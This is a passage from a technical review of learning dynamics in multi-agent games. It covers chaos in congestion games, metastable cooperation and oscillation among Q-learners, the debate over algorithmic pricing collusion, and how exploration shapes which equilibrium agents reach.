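Li and Yorke proved in 1975 that if a continuous map of an interval has an orbit of period three, it also has orbits of every other period and an uncountable "scrambled" set of starting points. Trajectories from any two points in this set come arbitrarily close infinitely often, but also keep moving apart by distances that do not shrink to zero. A system with such a set has Li-Yorke chaos. The two-route game has it for every *b* other than 0.5 if demand is high enough.

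The scrambled set may be so small that a randomly chosen starting point has zero probability of being in it. For example, the three-cycle at *a* = 21 proves Li-Yorke chaos, but each pass through the cycle shrinks a small disturbance to about 0.3 per cent of its size, which corresponds to a Lyapunov exponent of about −1.9 per round. Almost every simulation of this game would settle on the cycle and look regular.

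Chotibut and colleagues also proved that the game has positive topological entropy. If each day is labelled A when the split is near equilibrium, B when too many drivers are on route two and C when too many are on route one, the number of different sequences that can occur grows exponentially with their length. This result also concerns only what is possible, and typical runs may produce only a few of the sequences. Chotibut and colleagues expect, by analogy with well-studied quadratic maps, that for almost all parameters a typical run either settles on a stable cycle or varies chaotically over a range of shares. Their numerical Lyapunov exponents are positive in some regions and negative in others, so the theorem establishes less than a simulation with a positive exponent would suggest, but it applies to a far wider range of games.

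The theorem also holds for polynomial costs and any number of routes. With three or more routes, Li-Yorke chaos can occur even when the routes are identical.

### Are such large, synchronised steps realistic?

None of this happens in continuous time. The replicator equation for the game is proportional to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(b-x),$$

and every mixed population moves straight to *b*. The choice of discrete algorithm matters as well. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, compared multiplicative weights with a model of imitation and a biological model of selection. All three approach the replicator equation as their steps shrink, but with finite steps they can behave very differently, even in simple symmetric games with two actions.

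The critical demand of 796 also depends on how the drivers measure cost. If they divide all costs by *N*, then *a* falls to about 0.01 and the equilibrium is stable for any population. Chotibut and colleagues reply that this only hides the problem, because costs are then measured against the worst traffic jam a city could have, and drivers would need an extremely long time to learn from differences that are small on that scale. How strongly a population reacts to an imbalance is therefore a more useful test of whether the model is realistic than the size of *N* or ε alone. If the routes are identical, the equilibrium is unstable only if about a third of the drivers on a route with 60 per cent of the traffic would leave it overnight.

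Some people may react that strongly. *Unpredictable Dynamics in Congestion Games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2022) cites behavioural game theory experiments in which the estimated intensity of choice, the counterpart of *a*, is sometimes 10 or more. People in these experiments also discounted old experience, which changes the dynamics.

The assumption that all drivers update at the same time is stronger. If only a tenth of the drivers, chosen at random, revise their policy each day, the slope near the equilibrium becomes 1 − 0.1*ab*(1 − *b*), and the critical value for identical routes rises from 8 to 80. Chotibut and colleagues extended their results from a continuous population to a finite number of drivers, but their proof assumes that all drivers start with the same policy, learn the expected cost of both routes and update together.

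As practical support, they cite simulations of 20 devices choosing among three wireless networks. Multiplicative weights and a variant that uses only the cost of the chosen network did not settle and performed worse than simple greedy rules. But later work on the same problem attributed this to slow stabilisation, so these simulations are evidence of poor performance rather than of chaos.

### Mixed populations

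Real learners also differ in their starting beliefs and learning rates. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* extends the model to any number of types, each with its own rate $a_i$ and initial share $x_i$ on route one. Equilibrium requires only that the population's total share on route one equal *b*, so there are infinitely many equilibria.

All types respond to the same difference in cost between the routes, and each changes its log-odds in proportion to its own learning rate. The state therefore stays on a fixed curve through its starting point, so a single variable is enough to track even a population with hundreds of types. Each curve contains exactly one equilibrium, which the population reaches if all types learn slowly. If the routes differ and all types learn fast enough, the system has Li-Yorke chaos.

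The slope along the curve shows how slow learners can offset fast ones. If type *i* makes up a fraction $\mu_i$ of the population, the slope at an equilibrium is

$$1 - \sum_i \mu_i a_i x_i(1-x_i),$$

so stability depends on a weighted average of the learning rates. In the paper's main example, *b* = 0.3, and the population consists of two equal groups, one learning three times as fast as the other. They start with shares of 0.2 and 0.6 on route one. By this formula, their equilibrium loses stability when the two rates reach about 4.6 and 13.7. A uniform population with the same *b* becomes unstable at about 9.5, close to the average of these rates. Mixing rates therefore gives little protection here unless the population contains many slow learners.

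A larger simulation of 999 types with learning rates between 6 and 42 is also chaotic. The time average of the total share still converges to *b*, although the averages for individual types can differ from their values at the equilibrium on the same curve. In the example with two groups, some chaotic runs have lower costs than some cycles, though all of them have higher costs than the equilibrium. The proof of chaos requires every type to learn fast, so it does not cover a population with a few fast learners and many slow ones.

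### Shrinking and adaptive learning rates

Gradually reducing the learning rate eventually restores stability if demand is constant, but this can take a long time. If ε equals 1/√*n* in round *n*, then *a* is roughly *N*/√*n*. With two identical routes and a demand of 10,000, *a* falls below 8 only after about 1.6 million rounds, or more than 4,000 years of daily commuting. If demand grows in proportion to √*n*, *a* never leaves the unstable range.

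An adaptive learning rate responds to experience instead of following a schedule. Under the "Win or Learn Fast" rule, developed for small games, agents learn faster when they are losing. The rule stabilises gradient learning in all games with two agents and two actions, but each agent must know an equilibrium policy in advance. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2023), in *Chaos Persists in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Learning Despite Adaptive Learning Rates*, studied a rule for large populations that does not need this knowledge. The drivers keep a running average of the difference in travel time between the routes, weighted by their past learning rates. If one route has been clearly faster, they take small steps to avoid overshooting. If the routes look alike, they take larger steps to explore.

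This rule fails for the same reason that the average split is always correct. The weighted cost differences add up to the total change in log-odds, which stays bounded, so their running average tends to zero. The routes therefore appear equivalent on average even while traffic swings widely between them, and the learning rate approaches the highest value the rule allows. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues proved that Li-Yorke chaos persists in large populations. The period-three theorem doesn't apply when the map changes from round to round, so they constructed a scrambled set directly by matching starting points to sequences of zeros and ones. Their result assumes that the learning rate stays above a positive minimum, and it doesn't rule out adaptive rules that respond to the size of the swings instead of the average cost difference.

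### Memory loss and other regularisers

Discounting old costs can prevent chaos altogether. In the model of Bielawski and colleagues, drivers lose a fraction σ of their accumulated log-odds in each round:

$$u_{n+1} = (1-\sigma)u_n - a(x_n-b).$$

The new term works like exploration in Q-learning, and the fixed point becomes a quantal response equilibrium. Bielawski and colleagues proved that if *a* is large enough, almost every run ends in a two-cycle when *b* lies strictly between (1 − σ)/(2 − σ) and 1/(2 − σ), and the system is Li-Yorke chaotic when *b* lies outside that range. The outcome again depends on how long an abandoned route takes to recover. Forgetting erases part of the route's accumulated disadvantage, so it can recover in a single round even if the routes differ.

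| Memory loss σ | Equilibrium for *b* = 0.5 loses stability at | Values of *b* with a two-cycle at large *a* | Outcome for *b* = 0.4 at large *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *a* = 8 | only 0.5 | Li-Yorke chaos |
| 0.25 | *a* = 7 | 0.43 to 0.57 | Li-Yorke chaos |
| 0.5 | *a* = 6 | 0.33 to 0.67 | two-cycle |
| 1 | *a* = 4 | all | two-cycle |

Forgetting also makes the equilibrium unstable sooner, as the second column shows, and it does not make the outcome efficient. For *b* = 0.4, σ = 0.5 and *a* = 35, nearly all drivers switch routes every day. Route one carries about half the traffic on average instead of 40 per cent, and the average cost is slightly more than twice the optimum. Without forgetting, the average cost could never exceed twice the optimum, because the average share would equal *b* and the variance could not exceed *b*(1 − *b*). In this case, drivers who forget are easier to predict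 but worse off than in any chaotic run without forgetting.

With or without memory loss, the model's equilibrium attracts every mixed starting point whenever it is stable. But Bielawski and colleagues note that Follow the Regularized Leader, the family of algorithms that includes multiplicative weights, can produce chaos even when the Nash equilibrium is stable if the agents use a different regulariser.

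### Learning about rare disasters

A second learned quantity can have the same effect without a change of regulariser. In *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (2026), route one is exposed to rare disruptions, such as severe accidents, which become more likely as traffic increases. The drivers share a belief *q* about this risk and update it together with their policy:

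$$u_{n+1} = u_n - a(x_n - b + cq_n), \qquad q_{n+1} = (1-k)q_n + k(p_0 + p_1x_n).$$

Here *c* measures how severe the disruption seems, *k* is how fast beliefs change, and $p_0 + p_1x$ is the current risk signal. Crowding on route one raises the perceived risk only in the next round, when many drivers may already have left, so the correction arrives late.

For the paper's main parameters, with *b* = 0.3, fear of disruption lowers the equilibrium share of drivers on route one to about 0.2. At *k* = 0.865 and *a* = 14.02, this equilibrium is stable, but a stable three-cycle also exists. At *a* = 15.52, the equilibrium coexists with two chaotic attractors. The time averages of both the share and the belief still converge to their equilibrium values, so they cannot be used to tell whether the drivers have settled into equilibrium, a cycle or chaos.

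As the learning rate rises in this model, a single cycle of five rounds eventually replaces all the other attractors, so a higher rate does not always make the behaviour more irregular. The number of agents can also affect stability, even in games without a common cost that grows with demand. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) found in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* that, in games with random payoffs, the range of parameters for which learning converges shrinks to nothing as players are added.

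Chaotic behavior can persist for a time after a chaotic attractor disappears. In the risk model, one such attractor disappears at *a* ≈ 15.89. Just above that value, drivers can behave chaotically for many rounds before they settle, and the average length of this phase grows without limit as *a* falls toward the critical value.

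## Slow value estimates, temporary cooperation and oscillation

Even two ordinary Q-learners taking small steps can behave in one way for a very long time and then change. Each agent updates only the value of the action it has just taken, so its estimate for a rarely taken action goes out of date, but the agent keeps acting on it.

### Four values instead of two probabilities

Goll and colleagues weight the step of each value by the probability of its action and follow the average change from one round to the next:

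$$Q_i \leftarrow Q_i + \alpha\, x_i\,(R_i + \gamma \max_b Q_b - Q_i).$$

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent has one value for cooperating and one for defecting, so the state has four variables. The Boltzmann Q-learning equation and the batch model have only two variables, the agents' probabilities of cooperating, and neither depends on the discount factor. In both, at *T* = 1, each agent's probability of cooperating reaches about 0.227 within a few hundred updates.

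The four-variable model has the same fixed point, because the bracket is zero there for every action and remains zero when multiplied by $x_i$. Away from that point, $x_i$ scales the speed at which each value changes, which can determine whether the agents ever settle. The discount factor also matters, because the value of a frequently chosen action now responds sooner to a change in expected future reward than the value of a rarely chosen one.

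### Two million rounds of cooperation

Goll and colleagues ran the actual algorithm with a learning rate of 0.01, a temperature of 1, a discount factor of 0.8 and starting values centred on zero. In one run, the agents began with cooperation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. They soon cooperated almost all the time and continued to do so for about two million rounds. Then cooperation collapsed, and after another long phase the agents began to oscillate.

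While both agents cooperate, the value of cooperating approaches 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15. The value of defecting should be higher, at 5 + 0.8 × 15 = 17, but an agent that hardly ever defects learns this slowly. Suppose its estimate for defecting is still 3 when its estimate for cooperating reaches 15, a gap of 12. The softmax rule then makes it defect about once in 163,000 rounds, and each defection moves the estimate only 1 per cent of the remaining distance to 17. If the other agent keeps cooperating, the two estimates take about 1.3 million rounds to become equal, according to the model's equation. If the gap were 11, they would take about half a million.

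This is a metastable phase, a long period in which behaviour looks settled although it is not at a stable fixed point. It leaves the agents open to exploitation. If one began to defect in every round, the other's value estimate for cooperating would take about 800 rounds to fall from 15 to 3, and that agent would keep cooperating for most of that time.

The probabilities of cooperation give little warning of the collapse, since only the value of defecting is still drifting noticeably. Goll and colleagues therefore recommend checking all the values before calling a policy stable. Running a longer simulation cannot always replace this check. At a discount factor of 0.97 in their model, two agents that both start at 0.9 stay in near-perfect cooperation for longer than it is feasible to simulate, although the equations rule out a fixed point there.

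### How the agents begin to oscillate

In another run the agents started with nearly equal cooperation probabilities, 0.5 and 0.48. The second agent's probability soon fell close to zero, while the first agent's stayed well above zero. This phase lasted until about round 70,000, when the oscillation began.

To see why the agents stay there, suppose the second agent never cooperates. Defecting then earns the first agent 1 per round, so the target for the value of defecting is 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. Cooperating earns nothing in the current round and leads to the same future, so its target is 0.8 × 5 = 4. With a difference of 1, the first agent cooperates with a probability of about 0.27, so it takes both actions often enough to keep both estimates near their targets.

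The second agent now faces an opponent that cooperates 27 per cent of the time. Its targets are about 9.1 for cooperating and 10.4 for defecting, and if its estimates matched them, it would cooperate about 22 per cent of the time. But it defects in nearly every round, so its estimate for defecting reaches 10.4 while its estimate for cooperating stays much lower. If the gap is 8, it cooperates about once in 3,000 rounds, and in the model the gap takes roughly 54,000 rounds to shrink to near its target.

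As the gap shrinks, the second agent cooperates more, and the first agent's targets rise. If the second agent cooperates a fifth of the time, the targets rise from 4 and 5 to 7.8 and 9. The two increases are similar, but the first agent defects more often than it cooperates, so its estimate for defecting rises faster and its probability of cooperating drops almost to zero.

The second agent then earns less, and its targets fall towards 4 and 5. Its estimate for defecting again moves faster, this time downwards, which brings it closer to the estimate for cooperating. The second agent therefore cooperates even more. The agents have now swapped roles, so the first hardly cooperates and has an outdated estimate. The same process then swaps them back in less time than the first swap took, and the swaps repeat indefinitely.

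### The threshold near 0.75

With a discount factor of zero, the agents settled around 0.227 from every starting point that Goll and colleagues tried. At *T* = 1, they calculated from the eigenvalues that oscillation begins at a discount factor of about 0.75. There the fixed point loses stability in a supercritical Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, so the closed loop that forms around it is stable.

The threshold follows from the Jacobian test. Close to the fixed point, any displacement that the agents share dies out, so only differences between them can grow. Move one agent's values slightly away from the fixed point and the other's by the same amounts in the opposite direction. Let *c* ≈ 0.227 be the probability of cooperation, and let *s* = *c*(1 − *c*)/*T* ≈ 0.176 measure how strongly that probability responds to a change in the values. For small learning rates, the displacement grows if

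$$(1-c)(\gamma - 1 + 4s) - c\,(1+3s) > 0.$$

The numbers 4 and 3 are what an agent gains from the other's cooperation when it defects (5 instead of 1) and when it cooperates (3 instead of 0). The first term comes from the value of defecting, which amplifies the difference between the agents if γ is high enough, and the second from the value of cooperating, which always damps it. Because the agents defect 77 per cent of the time, the first term has more than three times the weight of the second. The two terms cancel at γ ≈ 0.746. If the agents updated both values equally often, both weights would be 1 and the sum would be γ + *s* − 2, which is negative for every discount factor below 1.

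This condition does not depend on the learning rate. Smaller steps only slow the oscillation here, whereas they restored stability in the congestion games of the previous section. Near the threshold, one cycle takes about 3,300 rounds at a learning rate of 0.01 and ten times as many at 0.001. This fits Barfuss's point, taken from earlier work, that Q-learning can depart from the simpler equations even at a small learning rate.

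Above a discount factor of about 0.95, the fixed point becomes a saddle. It still attracts agents whose values are exactly equal, but small differences between agents grow, at first without rotating. In the real algorithm, the agents' random actions soon make their values differ, so this attraction hardly matters.

### Why the starting values matter

Agents with the same starting policy can have very different value estimates. When Goll and colleagues repeated the runs with starting values centred on 25, the most that any action could be worth at a discount factor of 0.8, the metastable phases disappeared. If every estimate is too high, taking an action lowers its estimate and makes the other action more attractive, so the agent keeps trying both. If the estimates are all too low, the agent neglects the alternative because taking an action raises its estimate.

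The starting level affects the path and the waiting time, but it did not change the type of long-run behaviour in these runs. Agents with high starting values still oscillated at a discount factor of 0.8, and still settled around the fixed point at a discount factor of zero, where no action can be worth more than 5.

The lag can also affect all of an agent's values for a situation. In *Emergent Fast-Slow Dynamics in Multi-Agent Q-Learning for Networked Stochastic Games*, Geng, Barfuss and Chen apply the same weighting to agents that play with several neighbours in a changing environment. The size of each value's update also depends on the probability that at least one of the agent's games is in the relevant situation, so values for rare situations change slowly whatever the agent's policy.

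### Sellers that learn to charge high prices

Economists have used uneven updating to explain why pricing algorithms may set prices above the competitive level. In the best-known experiment, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), Q-learning sellers consistently learned such prices without communicating. After a price cut, the sellers went through a punishment phase and then gradually returned to high prices, which was possible because each seller's policy depended on past prices.

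Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) showed in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* that agents without memory of past play can also sustain cooperation. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents each have two dollars and decide whether to invest them in a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor *g* between 1 and 2, and the agents split it equally. Each invested dollar returns only *g*/2 to the investor, so an agent always earns more by keeping its money. The agents use ε-greedy Q-learning, choosing at random with probability ε and otherwise taking the action with the highest estimated value.

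The two agents often end up in a cycle that Banchio and Mantegazza call spontaneous coupling. While both cooperate, they occasionally try defecting and learn that it earns more, and eventually one of them switches. The other soon follows, since cooperating alone earns little. Under mutual defection, their estimates for defecting fall quickly. Their estimates for cooperating stay close to what mutual cooperation used to earn, because they seldom cooperate. They return to cooperating at nearly the same time, so neither learns how little it would earn by cooperating alone.

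If the agents start with identical values, the cycle shrinks in the continuous limit to a point where each agent's two estimates are equal. This point exists only if

$$\varepsilon < 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}}.$$

For *g* = 1.8 the limit is about 0.67, far above the 0.1 or less that is usual in this research. At ε = 0.1, the formula for the time shares gives cooperation as the preferred action more than 99 per cent of the time. Lasting defection is a second possible outcome, and the starting values determine which one occurs. If the two agents start with different values, the system can be chaotic, though its time averages are similar.

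An ε-greedy agent takes each of two actions at least ε/2 of the time, so neither estimate can go millions of rounds with almost no updates. Goll and colleagues therefore mention ε-greedy choice as a way to reduce the moving-target problem. But it doesn't remove the bias, because Banchio and Mantegazza's agents still update the two values at very different rates and so keep returning to cooperation.

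A simple pricing game shows how much the outcome depends on the learning update. Two firms with no costs each charge either 0.5 or 2. Customers buy a total quantity of 3 minus the lower price, all from the cheaper firm, or half from each if the prices are equal.

| Profits | Rival charges 0.5 | Rival charges 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Charge 0.5** | 0.625 | 1.25 |
| **Charge 2** | 0 | 1 |

A single firm always earns more by charging the low price. Suppose the firms ignore the future, never experiment and update only their estimate for the price they charged. If both start at 2 and their estimates for 0.5 are below 1, they never discover that undercutting would be more profitable. If they also calculate what the other price would have earned, they soon switch to 0.5. Their estimates for the high price then fall to zero, and they never return to it.

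### The dispute over the word "collusion"

Economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for firms that keep prices high by punishing those who undercut. Memoryless sellers can't punish, and Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, call these sellers' high prices "spurious collusion", a term they credit to later work by Calvano and co-authors. Banchio and Mantegazza still describe spontaneous coupling as collusion, because its outcomes look the same as those of firms that punish each other but observe each other imperfectly.

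Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, find the same threshold in a game where cooperating costs the agent *c* and gives the other agent *b*. In that game, the threshold is ε < 1 − √(*c*/*b*). They attribute this cooperation to insufficient exploration and biased estimates, since defecting remains the better action throughout. That describes the mechanism fairly, but buyers pay the high price whatever the cause. The cause matters more for prevention, because better estimates should end spontaneous coupling but would not necessarily end punishment.

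The punishments are also disputed. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), Abada and Lambin attribute seemingly collusive prices to imperfect exploration. Conjeaud and colleagues cite research in which algorithms punished price increases as well as cuts, which would be unusual for a cartel. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) cites experiments in which colluding algorithms moved to competitive prices when they faced opponents they had not trained with. The review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) also notes little evidence that sellers commonly use Q-learning.

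Whether learning sellers keep prices high depends heavily on the set-up, according to 2026 work by Conjeaud and colleagues. They let two sellers change their prices at random times and varied how often both changed at once. Memoryless sellers that always moved together learned high prices if they explored little. With independent timing, their profits were close to the competitive level. When one seller went back to the high price alone, its rival was still charging the low one, so the two could no longer return together. Sellers that could react to the rival's current price kept prices high even with independent timing, but those that saw only the rival's average price since their own last update mostly did not.

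Exploration schedules matter too, because many experiments reduce exploration to zero and so freeze whatever the sellers have learned. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, kept exploration constant in a Prisoner's Dilemma where agents remember the previous round. With memory, agents face several situations and cooperation can be truly stable, as the next section explains. They measured the share of time that agents spent on each pair of strategies over 200 million rounds. They predicted which pair would prevail from the smallest gap between an agent's two values in any situation, reasoning that random fluctuations can more easily reverse a small gap. The rule separated mostly cooperative from mostly defecting cases well, scoring between 0.85 and 0.95 on a scale where always giving the same answer scores at most 0.5. For the payoffs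 used in this section and 10 per cent exploration, it predicts that defection prevails at every discount factor.

Critics also object that Q-learning is too slow to matter in real markets. Calvano and colleagues' sellers needed about a million periods, or more than a century of hourly price changes. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) tested newer actor-critic algorithms based on neural networks and found that they could reach high prices within 50,000 periods, or about six years. In 36 per cent of simulations, the learned punishments made a one-period price cut unprofitable. These algorithms adjust their estimates for many prices at once, so high prices can arise without a table that leaves the values of neglected actions unchanged. Frick's market was highly simplified, with two identical firms and no random changes in demand.

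High prices can also arise without Q-learning or punishments. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies sellers that repeatedly estimate demand with a wrong model and then set the price that looks best. The sellers experiment independently, but their prices still become correlated, which pushes prices up. The similarity to spontaneous coupling suggests that correlated errors are a more general cause of high prices than any detail of Q-learning.

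### What batches and frequency adjustment change

The remedies for uneven updating all make the value estimates of different actions change at more equal speeds. Banchio and Mantegazza proved that when the speeds are equal, a broad class of algorithms learns to play the dominant action, if the game has one and all agents keep exploring. Besides batch learning and frequency adjustment, a third remedy is to update the value of every action with the reward it would have earned. The agent must then know or calculate rewards it did not receive, and a platform could help by giving sellers more feedback.

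For Boltzmann learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma, equal speeds remove the oscillation and the long spells of cooperation. Both agents then settle at 0.227, the quantal response equilibrium. This helps if the aim is to compute an equilibrium, but the agents earn less reward than during the two million rounds of mutual cooperation.

Batches and frequency adjustment work better when used from the start to keep a wide gap from opening than when added afterward. An agent that defects only once in 163,000 rounds will usually have no defections in a batch of 5,000 rounds, so it learns nothing about defecting from such a batch. Frequency adjustment has a similar limit, because its cap leaves very rare actions with the same step as in ordinary Q-learning.

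Goll and colleagues think such changes treat only symptoms, because each agent's targets still move as the other learns. Sato and colleagues' work on rock-paper-scissors supports this view, since they found chaotic attractors in equations that already assume every action's value changes at every update.

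## When the starting point decides the outcome

The agents in the last example never settled. In many multistable games every run does settle, and the starting point determines where.

### Matching actions

Suppose two agents choose between actions A and B, and each gets 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Let *x* and *y* be their probabilities of choosing A, and *u* and *v* the log-odds. The Boltzmann Q-learning equation becomes

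$$\frac{du}{dt} = \alpha\Big(\frac{2y-1}{T} - u\Big), \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = \alpha\Big(\frac{2x-1}{T} - v\Big).$$

At a fixed point the two agents must have the same policy. If *x* were larger than *y*, the first equation would make *u* smaller than *v*, which is a contradiction. The fixed points therefore satisfy

$$T \ln\frac{x}{1-x} = 2x - 1.$$

Even odds (*x* = ½) solve this equation at every *T*. At that point the left side has slope 4*T* and the right side has slope 2, so the two curves meet only once when *T* is above 0.5 and three times when it is below. At *T* = 0.4 the solutions are about 0.145, 0.5 and 0.855, and at *T* = 0.25 they are about 0.02, 0.5 and 0.98.

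The Jacobian at even odds has eigenvalues α(−1 ± 1/(2*T*)). The larger eigenvalue corresponds to displacements in which both agents lean towards the same action. It becomes positive when *T* falls below 0.5, so even odds become unstable and two stable points branch off in a pitchfork bifurcation.

Below *T* = 0.5, the boundary between the two basins is the line *x* + *y* = 1. At *T* = 0.25, agents that start at 0.9 and 0.11 both end up choosing A about 98 per cent of the time, while agents that start at 0.9 and 0.09 end up choosing B just as often. The two runs move apart near the middle point, but this is not chaos because both then settle.

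Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, showed that at any positive temperature, areas shrink in log-odds coordinates, which rules out closed loops in the plane. Every run of the equation in a two-agent, two-action game therefore ends at a fixed point. They believe an earlier study that reported limit cycles mistook slow convergence for cycling.

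### A small payoff difference

The pitchfork depends on exact symmetry. If the payoff for matching on A is 1.1 instead of 1, the right side of the fixed-point equation becomes 2.1*x* − 1, and even odds no longer solve it. Three fixed points still exist at low temperatures, but as *T* rises, the stable point near B moves towards the unstable one, and at *T* ≈ 0.437 they meet at *x* ≈ 0.295 and vanish in a saddle-node bifurcation. The stable point near A remains, at *x* ≈ 0.87, and agents that had been loosely coordinating on B move to it.

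Kianercy and Galstyan mapped this for all symmetric games by writing the condition as $ax + b = \ln(x/(1-x))$, where *a* and *b* are combinations of payoffs divided by the temperature. Two curves in the (*a*, *b*) plane enclose the region with three solutions, and crossing either curve gives a saddle-node bifurcation. The curves meet in a cusp at (4, −2), which corresponds to the matching game at *T* = 0.5. A pitchfork bifurcation in a symmetric game should therefore become a saddle-node once the payoffs are slightly uneven.

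Kianercy and Galstyan found games with a single Nash equilibrium in which learning has three fixed points, provided that the agents have different temperatures and so explore at different rates. In one of these games, the first agent has an action that is always better, while the second only wants to coordinate with the first. The extra fixed points vanish when both temperatures become low.

### Raising exploration and lowering it again

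If a temperature rise has moved the agents from B to A, lowering the temperature again does not bring them back. The stable point near B reappears, but the agents are now in the other basin. This dependence on the path a parameter has taken is called hysteresis. In the matching game with uneven payoffs, hysteresis helps the agents because A has the higher payoff.

Exploration can also do harm. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, use a Stag Hunt in which two stag hunters get 3 each, two hare hunters get 1.5 each, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing while the hare hunter gets 2. Agents that start near mutual stag hunting stay there as exploration rises, until that equilibrium vanishes. They then switch to hunting hare and continue after exploration returns to zero, so their rewards fall permanently from 3 to 1.5 each. When both agents have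 the same exploration temperature *T*, the equilibria satisfy $T\ln(x/(1-x)) = 2.5x - 1.5$, where *x* is the probability of hunting stag. The switch comes at *T* ≈ 0.363, where *x* falls from about 0.82 to 0.02.

The stag equilibrium disappears first because the agents lose less by leaving it, so less exploration is enough to overwhelm it. If the other agent hunts stag, switching to hare lowers an agent's payoff by 1, whereas if the other hunts hare, switching to stag lowers it by 1.5. The equilibrium that survives is called risk-dominant. In a symmetric game, its action is the one that does better against an opponent that chooses at random, though another equilibrium may have a higher payoff.

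Leonardos and Piliouras proved that for any factor *M*, however large, there are games in which a period of exploration multiplies the agents' final rewards by at least *M*, and others in which it divides them by at least *M*, even if only one agent explores.

The survivor is harder to predict when the agents prefer different equilibria. In the game Battle of the Sexes, both agents want to choose the same action. Matching on one action gives the first agent 1.5 and the second 1, while matching on the other gives them 1 and 2. Two different exploration schedules for the second agent led to different final outcomes, even though the first agent's schedule stayed the same. The outcome in this game therefore depends on the timing and strength of exploration as well as the payoffs.

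### Cooperation in a changing environment

A stochastic game can make cooperation one of several stable outcomes even when defection gives a higher payoff in every round. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng and colleagues analyse a Prisoner's Dilemma with a good and a bad situation. An agent that cooperates loses *c* and gives the other agent $b_1$ in the good situation or $b_2$ in the bad one, with $b_1$ larger than $b_2$. The next situation is good if both cooperate and bad otherwise.

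Geng and colleagues proved that a joint policy is stable, under ε-greedy Q-learning and under actor-critic learning, if every prescribed action is strictly better than the alternative once future rewards are included. This gives three candidates:

- **Defection in both situations** is always stable. One agent alone cannot restore the good situation, so it would pay *c* for nothing.
- **Cooperation in the good situation only** is stable if $b_1/c > 1/\gamma$. A defector gets $b_1$ once and nothing afterwards, whereas continued cooperation is worth $(b_1 - c)/(1-\gamma)$.
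- **Cooperation in both situations** is stable if $(b_1 - b_2)/c > 1/\gamma$. A defector saves *c* now but spends the next round in the bad situation, which costs it $\gamma(b_1 - b_2)$.

With $b_1 = 3$, $b_2 = 1.5$ and $c = 1$, the thresholds for the discount factor are 1/3 and 2/3. Below 1/3, agents can only learn to defect. Above 2/3, all three outcomes are stable. Unlike the temporary cooperation in the previous section, this cooperation does not depend on outdated estimates.

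Cooperating only in the good situation is nevertheless fragile. If each agent acts at random 10 per cent of the time, it departs from its preferred action in 5 per cent of rounds, so the good situation lasts about 10 rounds on average. Recovery takes about 400 rounds, because both agents must cooperate by accident in the same round. Geng and colleagues' simulated agents started from defection and consistently learned to cooperate in both situations. They could leave a stable outcome because random sampling moved them out of its basin, a process discussed in a later section.

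### How exploration changes the cooperative basin

Geng and colleagues' work on entropy bonuses uses a harsher environment. Any defection ends the good situation, and nobody earns anything in the bad situation. The good situation then returns with a probability of 5 per cent per round, whatever the agents do. An agent that cooperates loses 1 and gives the other agent 5, and the discount factor is 0.9. Only the two agents' probabilities of cooperating in the good situation matter, so the basins can be drawn in a square.

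With a weak entropy bonus, η = 0.5, the cooperative basin covers about half the square. At η = 1.5 it covers the whole square except the edges. As in the Stag Hunt, this happens because the agents have much less to gain from staying at defection than from staying at cooperation. Defecting is better by only 1 when both agents defect, which is the reward an agent gives up by cooperating, while cooperating is better by about 24 when both cooperate, because a defection would forfeit a long run of good rewards. A moderate bonus can therefore dislodge the agents from defection but is far too weak to dislodge them from cooperation.

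Solving the fixed-point equation for these parameters shows how the outcomes change.

| Entropy bonus η | Stable probabilities of cooperating in the good situation |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 and almost 1 |
| 1.5 | almost 1 |
| 3 | 0.52 and almost 1 |
| 5.5 | 0.51 |

The defecting outcome disappears at η ≈ 0.89. From η ≈ 1.96, a second stable point appears near even odds, where agents act almost at random. At η = 3, two agents with equal policies keep cooperating only if they start above about 0.82. Beyond η ≈ 4.7, even these agents stop cooperating. More exploration therefore helps only within a limited range, which depends on the payoffs and the discount factor, and designers may not know these in advance.

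### The same equilibria with different basins

In these examples exploration moves or removes the equilibria, but a learning rate can change their basins without moving them. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which agents remember only whether both cooperated in the previous round. For a range of discount factors, the game has two equilibria. In one, both agents always defect. In the other, both play "grim trigger", which here means cooperating only after a round of mutual cooperation. After each large batch of experience, an agent moves its values a fraction α of the way towards those of its best reply.

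With α = 1, agents switch to the best reply at once, and a quarter of random starts lead to grim trigger. For smaller α, that share can be anywhere between 1/16 and 3/4, depending on the payoffs and the other parameters.

For example, one agent may start by always defecting and the other by playing grim trigger. Each agent's best reply is to adopt the other's strategy, so whichever switches first decides the outcome. With α = 1, both outcomes are equally likely. When α is small, an agent must close the gap between its values for cooperating and defecting before it switches, and it does so faster when its best reply is better by a wider margin. Three quarters of these starts lead to cooperation if the defector's margin is twice the other agent's, and a quarter do if it is half as large.

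Small steps therefore favour the outcome with the larger margin, whether or not that outcome is cooperation, much as exploration does. Martucci and colleagues' formula fitted their simulations well at small α and remained a good approximation up to about 0.5. They expect value margins to matter in other games too, but have shown it only for this one.

### The influencer's game

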